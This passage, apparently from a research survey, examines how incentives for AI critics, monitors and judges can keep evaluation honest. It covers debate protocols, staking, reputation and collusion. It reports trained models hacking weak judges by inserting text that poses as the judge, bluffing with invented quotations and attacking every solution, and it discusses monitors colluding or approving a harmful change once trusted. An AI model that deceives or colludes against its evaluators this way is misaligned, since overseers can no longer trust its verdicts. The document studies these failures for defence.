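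Real critics can search only so far, and a dishonest actor can exploit this. Barnes and Christiano named this the *obfuscated arguments* problem in *Debate update*. Suppose the actor claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both sides that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. The actor divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't show which without factoring the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time.

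The principal could require the actor to write out its whole argument in steps that a person can check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written-out argument can be too long to produce even when the actor's reasoning is short.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the critic's task in their 2025 protocol. The actor splits its claim into sub-claims, and the critic gives each one a probability of being true. The actor then picks a sub-claim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen sub-claim until they reach one that a human can settle. The actor earns more for identifying larger errors, and the critic loses the same amount. If one of ten sub-claims is false and neither side can tell which, the critic gives each a 0.1 probability of being false. The actor will probably pick a true one, where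 the critic is off by only 0.1, and if the actor splits that one the same way, the error shrinks to 0.01.

The critic can now beat an obfuscated argument, but it can also beat some sound ones. An honest actor is sure of winning only if its argument is *stable*: if each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, for some modest ρ. For the claim that most studies support a drug, ρ is 4 if two-thirds of them do, but 50 if only 50 out of 99 do, because one bad study would then overturn the conclusion. The protocol protects against dishonest actors only on average across questions, and the bound on the critic's effort grows eightfold with each extra sub-claim, or more than a billionfold for ten. The original proof also contained an error, which three of the authors later fixed by redefining stability.

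*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger guarantees for the same class of problems. In its protocol, the critic can win outright by showing that the actor's argument is too sensitive to single errors. Otherwise the critic picks a sub-claim to dispute. Suppose the actor says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, when in fact most don't. Then the actor has misreported at least a quarter of the papers it counted as support, so a critic that picks one of them at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing the lie. Eleven picks raise this above 95%. If settling each paper takes a second such round, the minimum chance per attempt falls to 1 in 16, and the critic needs 47 attempts to pass 95%. Under this protocol, each side does best by being honest on every question, whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also prove that no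 protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions.

These proofs assume the human answers the simplest questions correctly, and they don't show that training will find the honest strategies. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models on the 2025 protocol, using questions about long passages of text. The critic's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the actor's behaviour barely changed. Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the incentives and the way models learn. But the actor often wrote sub-claims that had little to do with the original claim, which could explain the results at least as well and more simply. Guan and Hou also list small models and shallow debates among their limitations.

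### Training against a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a much stronger model with the simple constant-sum reward in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge's verdicts supply the reward. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both actor and critic on competition-style maths problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with frozen weights, and it voted eight times on each answer. On its own, the judge solves about 67% of the held-out problems. The actor started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers had the true answers but used them as a reward only in a comparison run.

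| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. This is a gain of only two percentage points, and the more important benefit came after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, the actor's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth declined steadily. With a critic, the correlation lasted much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. A principal without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so it needs a method that is safe to leave running.

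Without a critic, the actor learned to insert passages posing as the judge or an opponent. These appeared in about 90% of its answers 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them 60% of the way through. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the actor still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it did not pose as the judge or an opponent.

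The size of the effect is uncertain. Kenton and colleagues pooled four runs with a critic and three without, and had a single run with true answers. They estimate a 99.87% probability that the critic raised peak accuracy, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also cut the learning rate to a quarter for the runs with a critic, and only half of each batch trained the actor. An actor that learns more slowly takes longer to find a judge's weaknesses, so slower learning may explain part of the delay, though it less obviously explains the higher peak.

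The critic's reward also overrode its instructions. In one prompt, the researchers told it to confirm correct solutions and described misleading the judge as a failure of its role. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved just like a critic told to argue against every solution. It pointed out skipped steps, which often persuaded the judge, and quibbled about the wording of problems, which occasionally won a vote or two. Training had a similar but more useful effect on the actor, which learned to ignore an instruction to give wrong answers and reached about the same peak accuracy as before.

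In another test, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied on bluffs, such as made-up quotations from the actor, and the judge often believed them. When the actor could reply to the critique, accuracy rose nearly to the level reached with the normal judge and a single critique, although the actor's replies also resorted to capital letters and accusations.

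It's less clear whether the critic itself has to learn. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments, using a critic with frozen weights worked no better than using none. But they cite another experiment that, instead of training, sampled many outputs and kept the best. There, critiques improved accuracy, but optimising the critic as well added little.

A critic may also know the right answer but fail to convince the judge. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so well. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) identifies two conditions for a critic to help without any training. The critic has to be better than the unaided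 judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to treat the critique as a claim to verify instead of summarising it. The judge's raw ability did not predict whether a critic would help.

### Critics that exploit the judge

Kenton and colleagues obtained these results only after restricting the critic. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. This is close to the last row of the first table. The researchers set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. This kept the game balanced, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and could occasionally dominate. The limits also left it less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, this kind of training leads to hacking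 the judge by default unless developers restrict the players.

A concurrent experiment that they discuss supports this view. In it, a Qwen3 model was trained as both actor and critic on competition maths, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The actor's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh and emphatic language. In a version with two critiques, the critic first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in its final turn, when the actor could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The actor's accuracy can rise even while this happens, as long as its wrong answers lose more votes than its right ones.

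Several differences could explain why Kenton and colleagues' judge held up better:

- The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, so its critic had few real faults to find. An honest critic earns almost nothing when most answers are right.
- The Llama judge was weaker. A stronger judge in the same experiment slowed the deterioration but did not stop it. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge was also easy to bluff.
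- The Qwen critic could write up to 768 tokens, several times as much as Kenton and colleagues allowed.

The critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, so having the last word can't alone explain the contrast. Both teams tested judges of different strength, and Kenton and colleagues also ran the critic with and without word limits, but these comparisons don't show how much each difference contributes to the contrast. The Qwen results also come from a single random seed.

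### Flaws a critic can and can't cover

A critic can point out faults that a judge overlooks, but a judge that weighs evidence badly will weigh the critic's evidence badly too. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an experiment that separates these two flaws in a simplified version of the word game Codenames. The actor, a small Llama model, gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it hits one of four bad words. The true score is how many of the six good words it guesses before stopping.

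The researchers wrote simulated overseers with known flaws. A *lazy* one ignores two of the good words, a *negligent* one ignores two of the bad words, and a *biased* one halves the similarity of two bad words. In the basic protocol, the overseer estimates the score by itself. In consultancy, the second protocol, the actor lists the good words it is aiming for and the overseer checks only those, so laziness no longer matters. In the third, a trained critic names bad words that it claims the program will guess before one of the actor's targets. The overseer only has to check those objections, so negligence no longer matters. None of the protocols corrects for bias, because the overseer still judges every objection using its distorted sense of similarity.

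The researchers tested how far the actor could exploit each flaw by adding a reward for scoring better with the flawed overseer than with a flawless one. The last column of the table shows the results with this extra reward at a strength of 0.75.

| Protocol | Overseer | True score, normal reward | True score, extra reward for fooling the overseer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | Flawless | 3.29 | 3.29 |
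| Basic | Negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Consultancy | Negligent | 2.70 | 2.35 |
| Critic | Negligent | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Critic | Biased | 2.60 | 2.40 |

In the second row, the overseer estimated the scores at 4.22 and 4.00, so its estimates barely reflected the drop. The overseer was also easier to fool in the basic protocol. Even when it ignored only one bad word, a strength of 0.375 lowered the true score by about 0.65. Under consultancy, it took the stronger flaw and a strength of 0.75 to lower the true score by about 0.3.

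The experiment shows the mechanism clearly, but the game guarantees part of the result, because the researchers chose flaws that each protocol either removes completely or doesn't affect. They also rewarded only the actor for fooling the overseer, so the critic had no incentive to mislead anyone. The judge's preference for long critiques in Kenton and colleagues' experiment was a bias in this sense. More criticism could not have corrected it, and the word limit worked by restricting what the judge saw.

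The Codenames experiment also shows how the form of a reward can distort the actor's behaviour. At first, the actor earned one point per target word if the overseer accepted its list, and nothing otherwise. It learned to name a single safe target, because adding a wrong word lost it more points than adding a right one gained. The researchers had to make the reward rise exponentially with the number of targets and adjust the rate during training.

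### Several critics at once

A principal could hire several critics so that one might find what the others miss, but it must then decide who gets the credit. Suppose 20% of answers are faulty and the principal hires five critics. A careful check costs a critic 1 and has an independent 50% chance of finding the fault if there is one. The table shows the smallest reward that makes checking worthwhile for a critic that expects the others to check, and the principal's average payment per faulty answer at that reward.

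| Who gets the reward | Reward needed | Average payment per faulty answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every critic, if any of them finds the fault | 160 | 775 |
| Every critic that finds it | 10 | 25 |
| The critics that find it, in equal shares | 26 | 25 |
| A critic whose objection changes the verdict | 160 | 25 |

The first scheme encourages *free-riding*. The other four critics find the fault about 94% of the time, so a fifth critic that skips the work usually gets the bonus anyway. The other three schemes pay critics only for faults they find, so they cost the same on average, but they encourage different behaviour. Paying every finder in full pays for two or three copies of the same objection on average, and it gives critics no reason to look for faults that others are likely to miss.

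Crediting a critic only when its objection changes the verdict gives it a reason to look for subtle faults, because it earns nothing for a fault that another critic also reports. However, if two critics report the same serious fault, removing either report would leave the verdict unchanged, so neither critic is rewarded. In this example, a careful critic would earn its reward on only one answer in 160, which is a very noisy training signal. Splitting the credit equally is a reasonable compromise when critics often find the same faults.

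The reward also has to depend on whether the new verdict is correct. Kenton and colleagues' prompts told the critic to find the "single, outcome-changing error", but its reward rose with every vote against the actor, whether or not the vote was correct. Rewarding changed verdicts would not fix this by itself, because a false criticism that convinces the judge also changes the verdict. The principal would have to check some of the changed verdicts against known answers or have a more reliable judge review them.

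The risk of rejecting a sound answer also grows with the number of objections. In the Codenames experiment, the critic made three objections, and the overseer only had to accept one for the clue to be rejected. Under this rule, a judge that wrongly accepts 5% of baseless objections will reject 14% of sound answers if the critic makes three objections to each, and 40% if it makes ten.

Critics that can read each other's reports may make this worse. The monitors in the earlier example notice something suspicious in 80% of harmful transcripts and 10% of harmless ones, and 10% of transcripts are harmful. With a bounty of 4 and a penalty of 1, a monitor gains on average by flagging anything more than 20% likely to be harmful. Suppose the monitors report in turn, and the first two both flag a transcript. A third that notices nothing should still put the chance of harm at about 61%, so it flags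 the transcript too, as does every monitor after it. The first two are both mistaken on 1% of harmless transcripts, and the later monitors then repeat the mistake. The principal may see ten flags that contain no more evidence than two. It can prevent such cascades by collecting all the reports before any critic sees the others, and merging duplicates afterwards.

The number of critics is therefore part of the incentive design. Ray's *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* analyses a theoretical model in which a principal chooses both the size of a team and its rewards. The best size depends on the circumstances, but the best rewards do not. The agents in the model work together on projects rather than competing to find faults, so the result may not apply to critics. In the example above, where each critic is paid only if its objection changes the verdict, going from five critics to two would cut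 the reward needed from 160 to 20, but would also lower the chance of finding a fault from 97% to 75%.

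## Deposits, reputation and the cost of a bad verdict

A critic whose objection fails gets no reward, but it usually loses nothing it already had. A principal can penalize bad verdicts more heavily by requiring the evaluator to deposit a *stake*, something of value that it forfeits if its verdict proves wrong.

### What an evaluator has to lose

*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) studies how a government can keep the people who enforce its laws from taking bribes. One method is to monitor enforcers and pay them more than the market wage, so that they lose the difference if the government catches them taking bribes and dismisses them. The government can recover the cost of the higher wage by charging enforcers an entrance fee, which works like a bond.

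Suppose an evaluator gains g from a false verdict, the principal detects a false verdict with probability p, and the evaluator then forfeits a stake S. Compared with honesty, the false verdict is worth g − p × S on average, so honesty is the better choice when

S > g / p.

With a gain of 10 and a 5% chance of detection, the stake has to exceed 200. A job that pays 20 a year above the market wage provides a stake of about this size if the evaluator expects to keep it for ten years (ignoring interest). But this stake shrinks each year, and in the last year the evaluator has only 20 left to lose, which deters gains of up to 1. A cash bond that the principal returns at retirement stays at its full amount until then.

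The required stake rises quickly as detection becomes rarer. If the principal detects one false verdict in a thousand, the stake must exceed 10,000. In theory, a principal could save money by checking very rarely and imposing enormous penalties. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* notes that this "burn them in oil" solution arises naturally in certain economic models, but that governments must respect the principle that the punishment should fit the crime.

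Honest evaluators also lose more from the principal's mistakes when stakes are large. If the principal wrongly penalises 1% of honest verdicts, the stake has to exceed g / (p − 1%), or 250 in the example, and an honest evaluator loses 2.5 per verdict on average. If the principal penalises honest verdicts as often as false ones, no stake is large enough to deter false verdicts.

The formula also depends on the evaluator's gain, which can far exceed any deposit it could make. A developer that expects to earn 50 million from a release could offer an evaluator 1 million to approve it. With a 5% chance of detection, the stake would have to exceed 20 million to deter the evaluator from accepting. If the release then caused billions in damage, the forfeited stake would cover little of it.

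### Deposits that anyone can challenge

Much of the practical experience with staking comes from blockchains, shared public ledgers whose programs can hold deposits and pay them out automatically. The prediction market Polymarket, where people bet on real events, uses a program called UMA's Optimistic Oracle to decide which side won. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes the process. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond. If nobody disputes the outcome during a fixed challenge period, the program accepts it. Otherwise the dispute can go to a vote among holders of UMA's digital token. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), the challenge period lasts from two hours to two days, and voters who choose the wrong outcome lose some of their stake.

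Disputes are rare. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes through November 2025, a rate of about 1%. Under Polymarket's newer contracts, a first dispute usually leads to a new proposal, and a second can lead to a vote. The median time from a second dispute to settlement was 2.8 to 3.7 days, depending on the contract.

This makes the process cheap, but a low dispute rate doesn't show that the undisputed proposals are right, because the rate would also be low if nobody checked them. On Polymarket, people who have bet on an event have a reason to check and can often look up the result. A company could use the same process for its code monitor by having the monitor's operator deposit money with each clean verdict and delaying the merge for two days. But the customers who would suffer from a bad change can't read the code, so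 the company would have to find its own challengers.

### When cheating is rare, checking doesn't pay

Those challengers are in the same position as the evaluator in the inspection game, because checking costs more than it earns when cheating is rare. Blockchain designers call this the *verifier's dilemma*. *opML* (2024), a design for verifying machine-learning computations on a blockchain, puts the tipping point at a cheating rate of

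c / (R + L),

where c is the cost of a check, R the reward for catching a cheat, and L the checker's own loss if a cheat goes undetected. With c = 1, R = 60 and L = 40, this is 1%. Someone who cheats on 0.5% of tasks will never get caught by rational checkers, because none of them will look.

*It Takes Two* (2024) proves that no incentive scheme of the basic kind has an equilibrium in which the party doing the work always behaves honestly and the verifiers always check honestly. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for systems that process transactions outside the main blockchain, even with only one party on each side. A larger deposit from the party doing the work doesn't solve the problem. In the inspection game, a larger penalty for the actor reduced checking and left the actor's behaviour unchanged.

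Truebit, a system for outsourcing computation, gets around the theorem by making sure there are errors to find. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, explain that paying people to check gives them no reason to check properly, while paying only for errors gives them no reason to look when they expect none. Truebit therefore offers a prize for finding errors that it deliberately injects:

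1. A *solver*, chosen by lottery, prepares a correct and an incorrect solution. It publishes a digital fingerprint of each, which fixes the contents without revealing them.
2. A random draw decides which solution the solver has to submit. On average, it has to submit the incorrect one in one task out of a thousand.
3. Verifiers check the submission and decide whether to challenge it, without knowing the result of the draw.
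4. If the error was forced, the challengers win a jackpot and the customer receives the correct solution. If it wasn't, the solver and the challenger narrow their dispute down to one step of the calculation, which the blockchain checks. The loser forfeits its deposit.

The arithmetic is the same as for planted cases, with a prize instead of a penalty. If a check costs 1, a lone verifier needs a jackpot of more than 1,000 to break even. Truebit never pays out more than a third of its prize fund at once, so the fund has to hold more than 3,000 times the cost of checking the hardest task. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that customers would pay a tax of 5 to 50 times the cost of the computation, and say the right rate has to be found partly by experiment.

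A jackpot also attracts people who want the money without doing the work. If the deposit were 10 and the expected jackpot 1,000, a solver could submit a wrong answer, challenge it under another name and gain 990. Deposits therefore have to exceed the expected jackpot. A verifier could also challenge under several names to collect several shares, so the total jackpot halves with each additional challenger. But this allows an attacker who finds a forced error to challenge it a hundred times and reduce the jackpot to almost nothing. If that drives honest verifiers away, the attacker can submit a false result of its own.

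As a defence, Teutsch and Reitwießner have verifiers choose tasks at random. With an average of five honest verifiers per task, the chance that at least one checks a given task is over 99%. But this assumes enough verifiers stay after the attacker has spoiled their prizes. The designers also concede that no penalty can deter every attacker, because a false result may be worth an unknown amount to someone outside the system.

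In another attack, the solver announces that its error was *not* forced, so verifiers know there is no jackpot and stop looking. The proposed fix discards the solver's solutions and draws a new solver for the task, which gives verifiers a reason to check again. It also destroys half of the first solver's deposit and gives the other half to whoever reported the leak. Planted cases have a similar problem, since a hint that a case is real can be as damaging as a hint that it is planted.

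Forced errors would be harder to use with a coding agent. Each Truebit task has a single correct output, so the blockchain can settle any dispute. Many code changes can fix the same bug, and reviewers may disagree about which are acceptable. The company would also have to keep the broken changes out of its live system, and it would be training or instructing the agent to write convincing sabotage. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes replacing the jackpots with several solvers per task and starting a dispute whenever they disagree. This avoids deliberate errors, but it doesn't detect mistakes that all the solvers share.

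### Juries and validators paid to match the majority

Recalculating a step can't settle a dispute that requires judgement. *Accord* (2026) describes how Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, uses paid juries. Jurors deposit tokens as a stake, and those who deposit more are more likely to serve. They vote in secret, and those who vote with the majority receive fees plus the stakes of those who don't. Each appeal doubles the size of the jury and adds one juror. Three appeals therefore increase a jury from 3 to 31, and the number of jurors someone would have to bribe to win a majority from 2 to 16.

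*An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) points out that without such payments, jurors may as well toss a coin. But the payments reward jurors for predicting each other, which can lead them to coordinate on an uninformative answer. They can also penalise the most perceptive juror. Suppose a juror is certain that a code change contains a subtle fault, and each of the other two jurors has a 30% chance of noticing it and voting "faulty". She earns 3 for siding with the majority and loses 10 otherwise. If she votes "faulty", she is in the majority 51% of the time and loses 3.4 on average. If she votes "sound", she is in the majority 91% of the time and gains 1.8 on average.

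*Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) found in experiments that juries reach correct verdicts when most jurors are well informed and the payments are set appropriately. Evidence from real disputes is thinner. According to the 2020 paper, there was no known study of Kleros's error rate. Wen and colleagues had five language models judge 259 disputed Polymarket questions, and the best matched UMA's final decision 89.58% of the time. This agreement suggests that most decisions follow from public evidence, but it doesn't measure how many were right. Wen and colleagues don't report how often a simple guess, such as always answering "No", would have matched.

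A few large holders can also control votes weighted by tokens. *SoK* (2025) reports that the five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes, and the largest 13 more than 65%, enough to decide a vote. According to *Accord*, one participant with about 25% of the voting power changed the outcome of a $7 million Polymarket question in March 2025. UMA's design assumes that buying enough tokens to corrupt a vote would cost more than the attacker could gain, but this participant didn't need a majority. Once a dishonest side wins, the system treats its answer as correct and takes the honest voters' stakes instead, so the chance of detection in the stake formula falls to zero.

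Some networks that pay *validators* to score AI models or services use a similar rule. In *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock* (2025), a validator earns more the closer its scores are to the stake-weighted average. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) describes a network where validators also earn more when their scores agree with the consensus over time, so both rules give validators a reason to copy each other's scores.

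Suppose 25 validators with equal stakes each score a model with a typical error of 5 points, and the model's quality changes by about 1 point per round. An honest validator's score will typically differ from the average by about 5 points. A validator that repeats the last round's average will differ by less than 2 points, so it earns more without testing anything. Secret voting prevents validators from copying the current scores but not the previous ones. If most of them copied, an operator could switch to a worse model and keep the old score for a long time.

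### Reputation as a running score

A principal that can check verdicts against the truth can keep a running score of each evaluator's accuracy, rather than its agreement with other evaluators, and use that score to decide how much work or influence to give it. The simplest version with a mathematical guarantee is Littlestone and Warmuth's *weighted-majority rule*.

Suppose ten monitors vote on each code change, and each starts with a weight of 1. The panel's verdict is the one with more total weight behind it. When the truth comes out, the company halves the weight of every monitor that was wrong. If there are n monitors and the best of them makes m mistakes, the panel makes at most about

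2.41 × (m + log₂ n)

mistakes. With ten monitors and five mistakes by the best one, the limit is about 20, however many changes they review.

The formula follows from two limits on the total weight. Whenever the panel is wrong, monitors with at least half of the total weight were wrong, so halving their weights removes at least a quarter of the total. After M panel mistakes, the total weight is therefore at most n × (3/4)^M. It is also at least the best monitor's weight, (1/2)^m. The bound doesn't require the monitors to be independent or honest, and it holds even if an adversary chooses the cases.

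The bound on the panel's mistakes requires the company to learn the truth after every round. If the company checks only a random 5% of verdicts and updates the weights after those, a bound of 20 covers only the checked cases, and the panel may make around 400 mistakes overall. The errors the company discovers are also often a biased sample. If engineers review every flag but rarely review passes, they find all the false alarms and few of the misses. The weights then shift towards monitors that seldom flag anything.

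The bound also counts every mistake equally. If only 5 of 500 changes are harmful, a monitor that passes everything makes five mistakes. The bound allows the panel up to 20 mistakes, so the panel could miss all five harmful changes and stay within it. The company can halve a monitor's weight for a miss but multiply it by 0.993 for a false alarm, so that a hundred false alarms reduce the weight about as much as one miss. This is closer to what the company values, but the company then has to recalculate the bound.

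For an evaluator that cares about future work, reputation also acts as a stake. If each future case brings a profit of 2 and the evaluator expects 100 more, it has 200 to lose. But reputation only works as a stake if a disgraced evaluator can't return under a new name. Under the weighted-majority rule, a monitor with three mistakes has a weight of 1/8, and re-registering restores its weight to 1. The company can remove this advantage by starting newcomers at 1/8 or less, but honest newcomers then have little influence until they prove themselves. Alternatively, it can charge an entry fee or verify who operates each monitor.

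### What a model can lose

A company that operates a monitor can deposit money, and the risk of losing it gives the company a reason to choose a better model and test it carefully. The model itself has no money to lose, so the principal has to look for other stakes.

*Weight in a panel* is the most straightforward, because reducing a poor monitor's weight protects the principal even if the monitor doesn't care about its weight and never improves. But copies of a model can accumulate weight. If nine of ten monitors are copies of one model under different names, they outvote the tenth until they have made four mistakes together. Assigning weight to each underlying model instead of each name would prevent this, if the principal can tell which monitors share a model.

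Continued deployment resembles the job that Becker and Stigler's enforcer doesn't want to lose. But a frozen model doesn't learn from the threat of being withdrawn, and would respond only if its instructions mentioned the threat and it had a tendency to act on it. A track record is also hard to attach to a model. An operator can retire a discredited version and launch a copy under another name, and a legitimate update can change the model so much that its old record no longer applies. Training a monitor to value its own deployment would make the threat more effective, but might also teach it to hide its mistakes.

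Withholding *permissions* limits what a false verdict can achieve. A new monitor might be allowed to approve only documentation changes at first, then changes to tests, and later changes to the payment system. This lowers g in the stake formula instead of raising S. It still works if someone copies or renames the model, as long as each new copy starts with the lowest permissions. After retraining, the monitor should have to earn its permissions again.

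*Training reward* is the only one of the four that directly changes the model's behaviour. If the gain from a false verdict were 10 and the chance of detection 5%, a penalty of more than 200 for each detected false verdict would satisfy the formula on average. But training uses limited batches, and if a batch contains 20 false verdicts, there is a 36% chance that the principal detects none of them. If that happens, the update reinforces lying. Adding more cases with known answers would probably work better than raising the penalty.

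None of these stakes reliably deters a model that builds up weight, permissions and a perfect record, then approves the one change that matters to it. The damage may be done before the principal retrains or retires it. A good record on ordinary cases is weak evidence of how the model will act when it has much more to gain, so the principal should limit what any single verdict can authorise, even for its most trusted monitor.

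### Registries for AI agents

Companies that hire unfamiliar AI agents face the same problem of matching a record to a model. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, the version of its model or software, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour, rather than being only a name or payment address.

ERC-8004, a standard launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, defines three public registries. The first records agents' identities, the second collects ratings from clients, and the third is meant to hold verdicts from independent validators, who could put up a stake. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the first two on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. It found over 170,000 registered agents, but only 3%, 4% and 15% of those on the three chains had a valid registration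 file that listed a service. Identities are also transferable, so an operator could in principle buy one with a good record.

The ratings were even less informative. On each chain, at least 98.7% of them came without evidence of a payment or a completed task. An agent's owner can't rate it from the same account, but can from a new one. The registry summarizes ratings as a simple average and sets practically no limit on individual scores, so one extreme rating can move the average to almost any value. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. On Base, submitting a rating cost a median of $0.0027, about 1/259 of the median payment volume per agent.

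Xiong and colleagues also looked for reviewers whose accounts got their first money from the same source, a sign that one person may control them. This test flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Some of these may be unrelated people who funded their accounts from the same exchange, so the true share of fake reviewers could be lower. But the researchers also saw groups of accounts rating many agents in sequence with the same scores and labels, which looks automated. Without the flagged ratings, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have no ratings.

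Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median or a trimmed mean. A median would stop a single extreme rating from dominating, but it wouldn't stop someone from submitting many ratings under new identities. The average rated agent on Base has 4.3 ratings, so five fake ones, costing about 1.4 cents in total, would usually be enough to control its median. The researchers therefore also recommend linking ratings to verified payments, limiting the influence of accounts with a common funder, and making influence more expensive, for example by requiring reviewers to put up a stake that they lose if their rating is successfully disputed.

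The third registry would be the closest to a system of staked evaluators for AI agents. Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of it on any of the three chains, and *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) leaves it out because it had too little data. So neither dataset can show whether validators with a stake would check agents more carefully than the reviewers did.

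## Collusion between evaluators and the systems they check

Even an evaluator with a stake may lie if the actor makes lying worthwhile. *Collusion* means that evaluators and actors, or several evaluators, act together against the principal's interest. A developer could bribe an audit firm, for example. Two AI models may share weights, training data or goals, so one could favour the other even without payment.

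### What silence is worth

The standard model of this collusion comes from the economist Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). An agent does the work, a supervisor observes it, and a principal who can't observe it relies on the supervisor's report. The supervisor can hide what she finds but can't forge evidence. She will hide it if the agent gains more from her silence than the principal would pay her for reporting, because the agent can then offer her more than the principal would and still benefit.

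Suppose a developer loses 100 if an evaluator reports a fault, and the evaluator earns 30 for reporting it. Any secret payment between 30 and 100 leaves both of them better off than an honest report. To rule this out, the reward r has to satisfy

r ≥ k × G,

where G is the actor's gain from silence and k is what the evaluator gets out of each unit that the actor spends on a favour. With cash, k is 1 and the reward has to be at least 100. If the developer can only offer favours that are worth 40 to the evaluator for every 100 they cost, a reward of 40 is enough.

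An earlier working paper with the same title, Tirole (1985), argues that most such favours are not money, because a principal could use a cash payment as evidence. Defence contractors, for example, give jobs to officials they have dealt with. Foremen in French state enterprises covered for their workers in return for a calmer workshop. Avoiding cash makes collusion less efficient but harder to prove, since the contractor can always say the official was the best candidate.

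The working paper also explains why the principal can't just pay the supervisor a fixed salary. Suppose a production engineer inspects a sample of a worker's parts and reports how many are faulty. On a fixed salary she has no reason to lie, so the company gets honest reports for an ordinary wage. But the worker could offer her a favour for a better report, and she would have no reason to refuse. If they can make such a deal secretly and the company has no other information about quality, her reports are worthless and the company would do better not to hire her. If the company later observes something related to quality, such as customer returns, it can tie her pay to that.

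Some reward schemes for AI evaluators fail Tirole's test. In the inspection game with its original numbers, a successful audit reduced the actor's reward by 1 and increased the evaluator's by 0.8 after expenses. Their combined reward fell by 0.2, so a pair trying to maximize it would prefer silence. To remove this incentive, the principal would have to raise the reward for a catch from 1 to at least 1.2, or to at least 2.2 if the actor's penalty were doubled. Agarwal and colleagues mention collusion as a reason to set both models' rewards jointly, though their coding experiment measured errors, not collusion.

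An evaluator could also collude by agreeing to stop checking. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes a supervisor who misreports what she found from one who accepts a payment to stop monitoring. Planted cases are better at catching a supervisor who has stopped monitoring, because she misses those too. A supervisor who still reads everything can report the planted cases and stay silent only about her partner's work, unless the planted cases appear to come from that partner.

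### When rewards for reports backfire

Rewards large enough to prevent bribery can bring back the problem of invented faults. Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, calculate when this happens. In their model, an enforcer can take a bribe from an offender, frame an innocent person, or extort money by threatening to frame them. Honest investigators uncover some of this and impose fines. Bribery stops paying when

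r ≥ f − q_B × (f_O + f_E),

where f is the fine for the original offence, q_B is the chance that a bribe comes to light, and f_O and f_E are the fines for bribery on the offender and the enforcer. Framing doesn't pay as long as

r ≤ q_F × f_F / (1 − q_F),

where q_F is the chance that investigators discover the framing and f_F is the fine for it.

Suppose all the fines are 100, and investigators uncover 10% of bribes and 20% of fabricated reports. The reward then has to be at least 80 to prevent bribery and at most 25 to prevent fabrication, so no reward prevents both. A reward of 50 would prevent neither, and in Polinsky and Shavell's model the best reward is always at one of the two limits. For a reward of 80 to prevent both, the principal would have to catch at least about 44% of fabricated reports.

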